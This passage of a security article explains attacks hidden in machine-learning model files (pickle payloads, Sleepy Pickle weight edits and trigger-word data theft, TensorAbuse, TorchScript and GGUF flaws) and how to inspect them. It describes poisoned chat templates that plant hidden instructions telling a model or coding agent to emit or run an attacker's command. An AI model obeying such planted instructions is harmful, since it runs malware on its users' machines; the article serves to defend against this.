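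Finding that explanation can take a while. One of the models was `ner-english-fast`, which picks out names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues went through the model's operations by hand and read the source code of flair, the library that produced it, to confirm that flair needs those imports. They concluded that the model was harmless, but noted that few users could do this much checking for every download.

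PyTorch files from before version 1.6 are not ZIP archives and contain several pickles one after another. The `pickletools` command stops at the end of the first, so it can miss a payload in a later one. Slaviero (2011) noted in *Sour Pickles* that `pickletools` is also stricter than the loader about some malformed files. If it stops with an error, the reader has not seen the rest of the program and should not load the file to find out what is in it.

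### Reading with fickling

A disassembly gets hard to follow once a file has thousands of opcodes. Fickling, which Trail of Bits released in 2021, translates the pickle into equivalent Python code. It runs the opcodes symbolically on its own version of the pickle machine, recording each function call without making it. Because fickling keeps track of the stack, it can also resolve names that come from the memo.

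Trail of Bits shows the result on a pickle of the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`. For the original file, fickling prints one line, which assigns the list to a variable. After the company adds a harmless payload that prints "Hello World!", fickling prints two lines, the first of which passes the print command to `eval`. Loading the altered file displays the greeting and still returns the correct list. A malicious model can likewise work perfectly after its payload has run, so good predictions are not evidence that a file is safe.

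Fickling's `--trace` option prints each opcode and the objects it adds to or removes from the stack, much like the table for the `print` example. The `--check-safety` option checks for calls that suggest an attack. For the altered list, it reports the `eval` call as "almost certainly evidence of a malicious pickle file".

The results for real models are harder to interpret because normal files also trigger warnings. Wickens and colleagues ran fickling's check on an unmodified PyTorch `data.pkl` and got warnings about `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, `_rebuild_parameter` and a call that updates an object's attributes, all of which are normal in a PyTorch file. When they added a call to `exec`, fickling reported it on a separate line below these warnings. A user who had learned to ignore the usual warnings might have missed the new one, so it helps to run the check on a trusted file from the same library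 and compare the two reports.

A report with no warnings is weak evidence of safety too. When Fickling finds nothing, its message includes a caution that the file may still be unsafe. Wickens and colleagues found a function in Python's standard library that could run code without triggering an alert in the 2022 version of Fickling. They told Trail of Bits before publishing.

Trail of Bits announced additions to Fickling for machine-learning files in *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), and its *Python pickle / ML models* describes the current version as a Python library and command-line program that can read PyTorch files. Fickling can also alter pickles and create malicious ones, which researchers use as test files. Kellas and colleagues used it to survey 1,426 repositories, so it can handle large numbers of ordinary models.

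### Effects that come after loading

A pickle can also set up code to run after loading. A harmless example is a pickle of `types.SimpleNamespace(predict=print)`, a plain object with one attribute. Loading it as `model` displays nothing, but calling `model.predict("hello")` afterwards prints the word. The file imports `print` without calling it, and BUILD stores the function under a name that the user is likely to call. A reader who looks only for suspicious REDUCE calls would miss this, but listing the file's imports would reveal `print`.

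Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, whose payload runs during loading but targets the model in memory instead of the computer. The payload can change some of the model's weights or replace one of its methods with the attacker's version, which then runs each time the program calls that method. Trail of Bits concentrated on methods that run at inference, but training code also calls a model's methods, so an attacker could presumably replace one that runs during training.

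The company built three demonstrations:

- **False answers.** The payload changed a few weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it treated "drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact and kept its other knowledge. The researchers calculated the change with a modified form of ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model. The payload can add less than 0.1% to the size of the pickle, and it checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
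- **Stolen data.** The payload replaced the inference function with one that recorded users' private text. When a later input contained a secret word, the model included the recorded text in its answer.
- **Malicious links.** The payload altered a model that summarises web pages so that it added harmful links to its summaries.

These attacks get around precautions that work against ordinary payloads. A firewall may stop a reverse shell from connecting to an attacker, but in the second demonstration the stolen text leaves in the application's normal answers. Comparing the stored weights with the originals also fails, because the weights don't change until the model is loaded. But the pickle has to contain the payload, so reading it before loading can reveal the attack. The inspection has to cover every pickle the program loads, because a payload in a file that contains no model can alter a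 model loaded alongside it.

Sleepy Pickle is a laboratory demonstration, and Trail of Bits reports no case of criminals using it. The closest evidence from real uploads is the group of models that Ali and Case saw act only after loading. They looked for harmful activity on the computer, so they would probably have missed a model that only gave false answers.

### A warning older than most of the files

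The danger of pickle was public knowledge well before machine learning adopted the format. Python's early documentation was optimistic. Epler quotes the manual for version 1.5.2, which suggested that pickle's inability to store code at least avoided smuggling Trojan horses into a program. As the `print` example shows, a pickle doesn't need to contain code if it can call functions that are already there. By the time of version 2.2, the manual had a section on the subject, Python's *3.14.6 Security*, which advised against loading pickles of doubtful origin. (The number refers to the section, not to a version of Python.)

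Python 2.2 also tried to enforce some safety by refusing to call certain callables unless a programmer had marked them as safe for unpickling. Guido van Rossum (2003), who created Python, wanted to remove these checks. In *new features for 2.3?*, he called loading pickles from an untrusted source "insane" and thought that nothing could help. The developers removed the checks in version 2.3 because, according to a Python design document, nobody had done the audit needed to show that they worked, bugs made them easy to get around, and people were better off knowing that a format was insecure than wrongly trusting it.

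After that, the manual relied on a warning. For years it read that pickle was "not intended to be secure" against malicious data.

The older wording is still in Python's archived documentation. The current version states more bluntly that the `pickle` module "is not secure" and that users should unpickle only data they trust.

Many programmers missed or underestimated the warning. According to the Made of Bugs article, few of the friends its author asked in March 2011 knew how easily an attacker could exploit a program that loads untrusted pickles. That August, Slaviero spoke on the subject at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011) lists the kinds of software in which Slaviero demonstrated such flaws, including web applications, a peer-to-peer program and a security product. Kellas and colleagues date public awareness of the problem to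 2011, although Epler had demonstrated it nine years earlier.

Machine-learning developers adopted pickle anyway because it comes with Python, the main language of the field, and can save almost any object, including instances of classes they wrote themselves. Trail of Bits adds that it lets developers stop and resume training and move a finished model to another machine. Pickle posed little risk while people loaded only their own files. The risk grew when they began exchanging models with strangers in the same format.

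In January 2021 Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub and recommended a safer format. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure they could trust a third party's model. PyTorch added its restricted loader the following year. Other libraries were slower to change. Zhou reviewed 33 libraries that work with Hugging Face and found 58 unsafe calls to pickle's loading functions across 15 of them.

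Pickle was still common in March 2025. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Some of those repositories also offered the same model in safetensors and kept the pickle for older software. About 21% offered only pickle, and users downloaded from these more than 400 million times a month.

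## Built-in TensorFlow and PyTorch operations that reach files and the network

A pickle can name almost any callable on the machine that loads it. A file in TensorFlow's SavedModel format can use only the operations that TensorFlow provides, but some of those read and write files or exchange data over a network. An attacker can combine them into a model that steals a private key without using pickle or exploiting a bug in TensorFlow.

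### How a SavedModel runs

A SavedModel is a folder whose main file, `saved_model.pb`, describes the model's graph in Protocol Buffers, a compact format for structured data. The `variables` subfolder holds the weights, and the `assets` subfolder can hold extra files, such as the list of words a language model recognises.

Each node in the graph contains the name of an operation, a list of the nodes that supply its inputs, and some fixed settings called attributes. For example, a node for `MatMul`, which multiplies two matrices, might take the user's data and a block of weights as inputs. The code that multiplies the matrices is part of TensorFlow and is not in the file. When someone calls the model, TensorFlow runs its own code for each node's operation and passes the result to the nodes that need it.

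Whoever makes a model file chooses the operations, how they connect and what they act on, which amounts to writing a program. An older version of TensorFlow's security policy warned that a graph may read and write files, send and receive data over the network, and start other processes, with the same permissions as the TensorFlow process.

The following harmless model doubles a number and also prints a word:

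```python
import tensorflow as tf

class Doubler(tf.Module):
    @tf.function(input_signature=[tf.TensorSpec([], tf.float32)])
    def __call__(self, x):
        tf.print("hello")
        return 2.0 * x

tf.saved_model.save(Doubler(), "doubler")
```

The `tf.print` line adds a `PrintV2` node to the graph. Saving the model doesn't print anything, and neither does loading it with `loaded = tf.saved_model.load("doubler")`. Calling `loaded(tf.constant(3.0))` prints "hello" and returns 6. The recipient doesn't need the `Doubler` class, because the graph contains the whole calculation.

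Operations that reach outside the model exist for ordinary reasons. Training data is often too large for memory, so a graph may read it from disk a piece at a time. `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` reads files of equal-sized records, and `InitializeTableFromTextFile` fills a lookup table, for instance to turn words into numbers. Other operations save checkpoints. `PrintV2` can write its message to a file instead of the screen. `DebugIdentity` passes a value along unchanged and sends a copy to a debugging tool, which may be on another computer. Training one model on several machines also requires operations that send data between them.

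### TensorAbuse

*My model is malware to you*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and Singapore Management University, examines how much damage an attacker could do with these operations alone. The researchers call the attack TensorAbuse.

The researchers first had to find out which of TensorFlow's thousands of functions an attacker could use. Many functions do their work while the developer is building the model and leave nothing in the file. Others, which the researchers call persistent APIs, add an operation that is saved in the model's graph and runs on the recipient's machine. The researchers developed a technique for identifying persistent APIs and found 1,083 in TensorFlow 2.15.0.

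The researchers then had to work out what each function could do, and the names are a poor guide. A person looking for network access would examine a function called `rpc_call` but might pass over `DebugIdentity`. The researchers used large language models to classify the functions by capability. They found five main capabilities, and the hidden ones they exploited include file access and network messaging.

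The figure of 1,083 counts every operation that survives saving, including ordinary arithmetic, not only dangerous ones. *My model is malware to you* uses only 20 of them to build five attack primitives (small steps that an attacker can combine) and four complete attacks. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, reran the four attacks using the published code. The last column of the table lists the conditions each attack depends on.

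| Demonstration | What the model does during a prediction | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| LeakFile | Reads a sensitive file, such as an SSH private key, and sends it to the attacker's server | A file the user can read and an open route to the internet |
| LeakIP | Contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's internet address | An open route to the internet |
| ExecuteCodeByInjection | Writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library | A later Python program that imports the library |
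| GetShell | Adds the attacker's key to the user's list of keys allowed to log in, and sends out the username | An SSH service on the victim's machine that the attacker can reach |

Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, a scanner from Protect AI, detected none of the four. The researchers reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan and said they were working with all three on the problem.

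Scanners have changed since then, but probably not enough. In November 2026, Ali and Case tested existing scanners on 29 published evasion examples, including some that abuse TensorFlow operations, and no scanner that works by reading the file caught them all. Most attackers still seem to rely on pickle, and they have little reason to learn TensorFlow's operations while pickle still works. Fickling, which examines only pickle files, detected 80% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

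### A second set of examples, and a problem with it

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, ran a similar search on a newer version, TensorFlow 2.18.0. They gave a language model the library's source code, its documentation and a web search tool. They asked it to find functions that remain in a saved model and can read or write files or send or receive data, even though this is not their obvious purpose. The language model's example code sometimes didn't fully work, so Nabeel and Starov recommend that a person check it. They verified their published list by hand.

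Nabeel and Starov hide each of their two demonstration attacks in a toy model that multiplies its input by five. The first model reads a secret file and sends it to the attacker, and the second fetches a malicious script from the attacker's server and writes it to the user's disk. They say the victim of the first attack only has to download the model, load it and make a prediction.

The code they print does not support that claim. Both examples use `tf.py_function`, which lets a graph call an ordinary Python function. According to TensorFlow's *tf.py_function*, the saved graph does not include the body of the Python function, and the operation must run in the same process as the Python program that created it. TensorFlow therefore advises against using it in a model that developers need to restore in a different environment. TensorFlow's documentation for a wrapper around an older version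 of the function adds that the operation causes an error after the graph is saved and reloaded. TensorFlow Serving, which runs models on servers, cannot serve such a graph.

This matters because both attacks depend on the Python function. The first uses it to extract the contents of the secret file before the model sends them, and the second uses it to unpack the attacker's script before the model writes it to disk. The function would be missing on a victim's machine, so the model would not send the file's contents or write the script. The attacks could still work if the victim also ran the attacker's Python code, but an attacker who can arrange that doesn't need the graph.

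The problem is limited to these two examples. The operations in Nabeel and Starov's list are part of TensorFlow and don't depend on `tf.py_function`. TensorAbuse is better evidence for the general threat, because Digregorio and colleagues observed all four of its attacks when they ran the models.

### How writing a file leads to running code

Nabeel and Starov found no operation that starts a program directly, so their second example relies on the shell profile, a script that runs when the user later opens a terminal. THC's *AI 0day trickery* (2025), which covers the unpacking of downloaded archives, also notes that overwriting the start-up file `~/.bashrc` or Python code in the user's `.local` folder can lead to code execution.

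Changing these files requires no administrator rights. The code may run hours or weeks after the prediction, in an ordinary terminal or Python session, which makes the cause hard to trace. Deleting the model does not remove the altered file, so a user who discovers that a SavedModel was malicious also has to check what changed on the disk. The attack fails if nothing reads the altered file, as may happen on a server that starts each job with a fresh disk.

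### Why a clean load proves little

A SavedModel's operations mostly run when someone calls the model, as the doubling example shows. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* therefore classes attacks that use them as runtime threats, and notes that these attacks need not affect the model's performance. TensorFlow may also run set-up steps when it loads the model, such as filling a lookup table from a file.

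A successful test prediction is only slightly better evidence that a model is safe than a successful load. One SavedModel can contain several functions, such as one for prediction and another for training, and calling one does not run the other. Graphs can also contain conditions, which the pickle machine lacks, so a malicious model could behave normally on test data and run its harmful operations only on certain inputs.

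Whether an unsafe operation runs can even depend on the weights. TensorFlow's older policy describes a graph with a harmless branch and an unsafe one, where a number in the checkpoint determines which runs. Someone can then trigger the unsafe branch by supplying a new checkpoint, without changing the graph. A company that lets customers upload their own weights for a fixed model therefore has to check the graph for such branches.

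### Listing the operations without running the model

Since `saved_model.pb` is structured data, a short script can list every operation in it. The script below reads the file without building or running the graph:

```python
from tensorflow.core.protobuf import saved_model_pb2

model = saved_model_pb2.SavedModel()
with open("doubler/saved_model.pb", "rb") as f:
    model.ParseFromString(f.read())

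for meta in model.meta_graphs:
    graph = meta.graph_def
    print("main graph:", sorted({n.op for n in graph.node}))
    for function in graph.library.function:
        print(function.signature.name, sorted({n.op for n in function.node_def}))
```

The inner loop is essential because TensorFlow 2 puts most of a model's computation in functions stored beside the main graph, and the main graph often contains little more than calls to them. In the doubling model, `PrintV2` appears under one of these functions. A SavedModel can also store its graph as text in `saved_model.pbtxt`, so it helps to check which files the folder contains.

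TensorFlow's command-line tool, `saved_model_cli`, can display a model's inputs and outputs, but its `run` command executes the model. OSV's *Code injection in saved_model_cli in TensorFlow* (2026) describes an additional flaw in `run` that let it execute Python code contained in the `--input_exprs` option. That code is in the command rather than the model, so the risk comes from running a command copied from a stranger's instructions.

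Operation names alone rarely show whether a model is safe. Ordinary SavedModels contain operations that read and write files, because TensorFlow stores the steps for saving and restoring weights in the graph. Ali and Case conclude that blocking these operations is impractical because harmless models depend on them. Anyone inspecting a model therefore has to check what each operation acts on.

| Operation | Ordinary use | What would be suspicious |
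|---|---|---|
| `SaveV2`, `RestoreV2` | Saving and restoring weights | A fixed path in the graph instead of one supplied when the user saves or loads |
| `ReadFile`, `WriteFile` | Handling images or other data files | Any path outside the model's own folder; any writing during prediction |
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | Reading training data | Its presence in a model meant only for prediction |
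| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` and later versions | Loading a vocabulary or a list of labels | A file outside the `assets` folder |
| `MatchingFiles` | Finding training files whose names fit a pattern | A pattern that covers home folders |
| `PrintV2` | Printing messages for the developer | An `output_stream` attribute that names a file |
| `DebugIdentity` and later versions | Sending values to a debugging tool | A network address in the `debug_urls` attribute |
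| `RpcClient`, `RpcCall` | Communication between machines | Their presence in almost any model published for others to use |
| `PyFunc`, `EagerPyFunc` | Calling Python code in the developer's own program | Instructions to run the publisher's script so that the model works |

Printing a node with `print(n)` inside either loop shows its attributes and inputs. The values of attributes such as `output_stream` appear directly. In the doubling model, that value is `stderr`, which normally means the screen. The path for `ReadFile` is an input, so the reader has to find the node that supplies it, usually a constant containing the text. If the graph assembles the path from several pieces or takes it from the user's data, the listing won't show the final value. That is a good reason to reject a model from an unknown publisher.

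An unfamiliar operation may come from an add-on library, which the user must install before TensorFlow can run the operation. The library contains compiled code that can do anything the user can. If the model's publisher also supplies the library, checking the graph does not protect the user.

Operations that each have a legitimate use can look like theft when combined. Nabeel and Starov give the example of a graph that searches a folder, reads a file and then passes data to `DebugIdentity`. They propose giving the graph to a language model, which would identify the risky operations, look for such sequences and explain its verdict, but they report no error rates. Their procedure loads the model to extract the graph, which is an avoidable risk because a script can read the file directly. According to Ali and Case, the TensorAbuse researchers also propose reading the graph, identifying the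 operations an attacker could exploit and checking their file paths and network addresses.

### What a TorchScript file can call

The most common PyTorch files store weights without a graph, so they have no direct equivalent of this problem. Their danger comes from pickle. PyTorch's closest counterpart to a SavedModel is TorchScript, a format that stores a model together with the program that runs it.

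Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* describes a TorchScript archive as a folder of code alongside pickle files. The code looks like Python, but PyTorch runs it with its own engine, which accepts only part of the language. TorchScript code cannot simply import Python's `os` module and run a command, so it has to work through PyTorch's built-in operators.

Some of those operators can read or write files. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) began studying TorchScript after noticing that `torch.load` accepted it even with `weights_only=True`, the setting that turns on the restricted loader. They found a way to run code on the victim's machine, and PyTorch acknowledged the flaw, which became CVE-2025-32434. Conference Intel's summary of their research, *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), puts the number of built-in operators at more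 than 2,000. Zhou and Song used two of them, `save` to write files and `from_file` to read them. They confirmed that the attack worked against Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM, a program for serving language models. Fixes are available, but projects that required an old version of PyTorch remained exposed long after the fixes were released.

TorchScript still seems to give an attacker less than TensorFlow does. When Digregorio and colleagues tried to rebuild the four TensorAbuse attacks with CVE-2025-32434, they reproduced only part of one, writing to the list of keys allowed to log in. They could not leak a file or an internet address. An operator that reads files is less useful to an attacker who can't send the contents out, unless the model runs in a public service that returns its output to them. But writing files is enough to run code later, and the attack takes effect when the model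 makes a prediction, as in TensorFlow.

The CVE concerned a setting that was supposed to block programs. `torch.jit.load`, the function for loading TorchScript files, has no such setting because it is meant to load programs. PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that PyTorch models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It also recommends distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code.

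### Exported programs

PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10 and directs developers to `torch.export`, which usually saves models as `.pt2` files. According to PyTorch's documentation, an exported program contains a graph of tensor calculations, the weights and some descriptive data. Comments in PyTorch's source code describe a graph built from ATen, PyTorch's core operator library, plus any custom operators the developer has added. Exporting removes nearly all of Python's control flow.

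This leaves an attacker less room than TorchScript does, but ATen includes operators that do more than arithmetic, such as `from_file`. Custom operators are also a risk if the user has to install the publisher's code to get them. No survey on the scale of TensorAbuse appears to exist for exported programs, so the safety of their operators is largely untested.

The more immediate danger in a `.pt2` file is pickle. In *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, ez-lbz (2026) reported that `torch.export.load` had no option to enforce safe loading and could fall back to unrestricted pickle, either because of a setting in the file or after an error. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and records that the PyTorch project had not yet responded. According to a later bug report on Hugging Face, the same part of PyTorch still loads weights without restriction in version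 2.12.0. A `.pt2` file from a stranger should therefore be treated like an untrusted pickle, even if every operator in its graph is harmless.

### What `torch.hub.load` executes

The `torch.hub.load` function runs code from a GitHub repository without limiting it to a list of permitted operations. It imports `hubconf.py` from the repository and calls a function in that file, called an entry point, to build the model. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, the entry point creates ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and can load trained weights into it. An attacker's `hubconf.py` could contain any Python code, and some of it could run when the file is imported, before the entry point is called.

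PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement* introduced the `trust_repo` parameter because `torch.hub` previously ran a repository's code without checking that the user trusted it. According to PyTorch's documentation, the parameter now defaults to `'check'`, which prompts the user for permission before using a repository they have not approved. PyTorch's source code exempts four repository owners from this approval: `facebookresearch`, `facebookincubator`, `pytorch` and `fairinternal`.

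The check identifies whose code will run but does not inspect it. Approval applies to the whole repository, so if an attacker later takes over the owner's account, the attacker's code can run without the user being asked again. A careful user can download the repository, read `hubconf.py` and the files it imports, and load that copy with `source='local'`. Reading the code is usually practical for a small repository but takes much longer for one with many dependencies.

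### Whether TensorFlow should do more

TensorFlow's security policy does not count malicious graphs as a flaw in the software. Under the older policy, an operation was vulnerable only if it did something outside its specification. A file-writing operation that writes a file is working correctly, even if the result harms the user, but a `MatMul` that let an attacker execute arbitrary code would be a vulnerability. The current policy also excludes many ordinary bugs. Memory errors in operations count as security issues only if an attacker can exploit them through a harmless, production-quality model.

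The official advice is to run any untrusted model in a sandbox because, according to TensorFlow, there are "no good ways to detect malicious models". TensorFlow's older policy described allowing only a few safe operations as possible in theory, but still recommended a sandbox.

The researchers accept much of this, and Nabeel and Starov also recommend a sandbox for any model from an untrusted or unverified source. They criticise existing scanners for flagging functions already known to be dangerous without analysing what less obvious ones can do. Someone who downloads a model from a hub sees the scan results and can easily mistake a clean one for approval. In the TensorAbuse tests, the scan results were wrong for all four attacks. Few users would guess from its name that a debugging function can send data to another computer.

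The TensorFlow team is right that it cannot simply remove these operations, because training and debugging depend on them. An allowlist of operations makes much more sense for models that only make predictions. Such a model might need to read a vocabulary from its own `assets` folder, but it should hardly ever need to contact another machine or write to the user's home folder. A hub could check a SavedModel's operations against the allowlist when someone uploads it, and a company could do the same before loading it. Some legitimate models with unusual operations would fail the check, and their publishers would have to explain what those operations are for.

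## Weights-only formats, and the code and publisher that still have to be trusted

A weights-only format stores only numbers and descriptive data. It has no way to name an operation or a callable, so its loader doesn't need an allowlist of operations. The best-known example is Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. It removes the danger from the weights file itself, but a working model also needs a configuration file, Python code and often a chat template. In 2026, researchers reported ways to run an attacker's code through each of those.

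### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* defines the format in about a page: the header's length, the header itself in JSON, and a block of raw numbers. A file with a single array called `w`, containing 1.0 and 2.0, takes up 72 bytes:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 56 | The header is 56 bytes long |
| 8–63 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` and two spaces | There is one array, `w`, with two 32-bit numbers, in the first eight bytes of the block |
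| 64–71 | 1.0 and 2.0 | The weights |

To load this file, the library reads the length, parses the header, looks up `F32` in a fixed list of number types and turns the last eight bytes into an array. A pickle loader imports any callable the file names, but nothing in this header can name one, and the library never looks for one. The header may include a `__metadata__` section for notes such as the model's licence. Its values must be text, and the library returns them as text.

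The format also requires the arrays to cover every byte in the block without overlapping, so a loaded file should take up no more memory than its size on disk. The library rejects headers above 100 MB because they could exhaust a machine's memory. It does not check the weights, so a file can contain infinite or undefined values. These may ruin the model's output but don't run code.

The header is easy to inspect without the safetensors library. This script prints the notes and the name of each array, and reports any bytes that no array claims at the end of the file:

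```python
import json, os, struct

path = "model.safetensors"
with open(path, "rb") as f:
    (length,) = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))
    if length > 100_000_000:
        raise ValueError("header too large")
    header = json.loads(f.read(length))

print(header.pop("__metadata__", {}))
print(list(header))
end = max((t["data_offsets"][1] for t in header.values()), default=0)
print("extra bytes:", os.path.getsize(path) - 8 - length - end)
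```

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to do the same over the internet by requesting only the first eight bytes and then the header, so a user can read a large model's header before downloading the whole file.

Besides being safer, safetensors can load models faster. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors and ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files. However, developers cannot save their own code with the weights in a safetensors file.

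### What the audit covered

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned a security audit of the safetensors library, which two Trail of Bits consultants carried out between 20 and 24 March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high and three of medium severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the consultants found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code.

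The consultants did find that the library accepted extra data after the last array. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. They built safetensors files that were also valid Keras models, PDFs, ZIP archives or TensorFlow record files. One program could then load a file as harmless weights while another opened it as a different, malicious model. Hugging Face changed the library to reject any file with extra data at the end.

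The consultants also warned that programs could read the same header differently. Hugging Face's library rejects a header that lists the same array name twice, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry and one popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from one file. Hugging Face's format description now forbids duplicate names but says that some readers may not enforce this.

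By 26 April Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch itself produces them. Hugging Face resolved at least one finding without changing the library. Its script for converting PyTorch files loaded untrusted pickles without restriction, and the remedy was a warning and a confirmation prompt.

The audit is good evidence that reading a safetensors file with Hugging Face's library is safe. However, it took two person-weeks and covered only one version of that library, not other programs that read the format or the much larger libraries that turn the weights into a working model. The library's small size makes the result more convincing. Hugging Face put it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the HDF5 library. It is also written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

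### How ONNX and GGUF compare

ONNX files contain a graph as well as weights, so they can express more than safetensors files can. Kellas and colleagues listed ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel among formats whose operations an attacker could abuse in specific settings, although they knew of no real attacks. Hugging Face's comparison of formats rates both as safe to download from a stranger. The TensorAbuse attacks have since shown that this rating overstates SavedModel's safety. The rating is more reasonable for ONNX, whose standard operations are mostly arithmetic, provided that the user doesn't install an extension library from the same stranger.

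ONNX's underlying data format limits a file to 2 GB, so larger models keep their weights in separate files and list their paths in the main file. The loader has to reject any path that points outside the model's folder.

GGUF stores more descriptive data than safetensors does. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of settings, a list of the arrays, some padding and the weights. People mostly use the format for quantised models, which store weights at lower precision so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them GGUF. Third parties redistribute many of these, so the person who made a GGUF file is often not the person who trained the model.

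The riskiest of the settings is usually the chat template, because it is a small program. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so attempts to reach the operating system from a template fail. According to Cyber Security News, SGLang was vulnerable because it used an unsandboxed Jinja2 environment. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format often come with a template too, usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. Choosing safetensors over GGUF therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although it puts the template in a separate file that is easier to read.

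### The GGUF files that needed a person's help

Attackers can use a model file even if it cannot execute by itself. In November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. The larger campaign, Mir2k, consisted of two "uncensored" language models with a Windows remote access trojan hidden after the last array of weights.

A GGUF loader reads only the parts of the file that the header points to and ignores anything after them, so the trojan did not affect how the model loaded or answered. Safetensors would have rejected such a file because of the change made after the audit. In one Mir2k model, about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan hid it from tools that check only the end of a file. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan so that it no longer contained the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

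The hidden program could not run until something extracted it. On 26 November, days after planting it, the attacker rewrote both models' chat templates to add a message, invisible to the user, instructing the model to begin every answer with the same line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, the command read the trojan out of the model file on disk and started it.

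The attack therefore worked only if the user had the version of the file with the new template, the model followed the hidden instruction, and the user pasted an unexplained command into a Windows terminal. Some people would still have run the command, since users often ask language models for commands and trust the answers.

The other uploader, timdedid, tried to remove the human step. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, timdedid's template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack targeted coding agents, in which a language model can run commands on the user's machine. It would do nothing in an ordinary chat program, where the model can only print text. With an agent, the user makes the decisive choice earlier, by letting it run commands without approval.

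Both parts of the Mir2k method had precedents. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and EvilModel had hidden malware in weights in 2021. Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining a poisoned template with a program stored after the last array. The attacker used the model's own answers to persuade someone to start the program, which weakens the argument that malware stored in a model is harmless because something else has to start it.

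Anyone who uses GGUF files from strangers should read the chat template as text before running the model. An ordinary template arranges messages and marks who is speaking. It may include a default system message or instructions for using tools, but it does not need a command, a web address or a rule triggered by a particular phrase from the user. Düzgün also describes gguf-radar, an open-source tool that checks for suspicious templates and unclaimed bytes without running the model and can remove them by rebuilding the file.

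### Converting a pickle safely

Many models exist only as pickles. Converting one to safetensors protects everyone who later loads the converted file, but the converter normally has to load the pickle first, which can run any payload it contains.

Hugging Face's own conversion service had this weakness. The company's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the service as the easiest method. The user enters the name of a repository, and the service downloads the pickle, converts it and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how HiddenLayer, a security company, submitted a malicious model and gained control of the conversion environment. That environment had internet access and held the access token for the official conversion account. An attacker could have used the token to propose altered models to any repository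 from an account that owners trusted. In a replica of the service, HiddenLayer also showed that changes to the environment could persist and affect later users' conversions.

The account had made 42,657 contributions by then, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted. HiddenLayer did not steal the token, but it said someone else might already have compromised the service. HiddenLayer reported its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them. The service was still running in March 2026, and Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert* shows that the service's script had recently changed.

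The safest course is to avoid conversion by looking for a safetensors version from the original publisher. Failing that, the user should list the pickle's imports and then convert it on a disposable virtual machine that has no passwords, access tokens or network connection. The code below uses PyTorch's restricted loader and assumes that the file contains only weights, or keeps them under the common name `state_dict`:

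```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("model.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
weights = weights.get("state_dict", weights)
save_file({k: v.clone().contiguous() for k, v in weights.items()},
          "model.safetensors")
```

Only the new `.safetensors` file should leave the virtual machine. If the restricted loader rejects the pickle, the user has to decide whether the model is worth the risk of an unrestricted load, and using a disposable machine becomes much more important.

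A converted file is hard to check reliably. An older version of Hugging Face's script reloaded the new file, compared every array with the one in memory and raised an error if any differed. It also checked that the two files were nearly the same size. These checks ran in the same process that had just loaded the pickle, so a payload could interfere with them. HiddenLayer's payload replaced the function that compared file sizes. A payload like Sleepy Pickle, which changes the weights during loading, wouldn't need to interfere with the checks, because the script would compare the saved weights with the already altered weights in memory and find that they matched.

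A better check compares the new file with the raw numbers in the original, without loading the pickle at all. PyTorch's ZIP archives keep those numbers in separate entries beside the pickle. The script below calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) for each entry, and reports any array in the new file that has no match:

```python
import hashlib, json, struct, zipfile

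def fingerprint(data):
    return hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()

with zipfile.ZipFile("model.pt") as z:
    originals = {fingerprint(z.read(n)) for n in z.namelist() if "/data/" in n}

with open("model.safetensors", "rb") as f:
    (length,) = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))
    header = json.loads(f.read(length))
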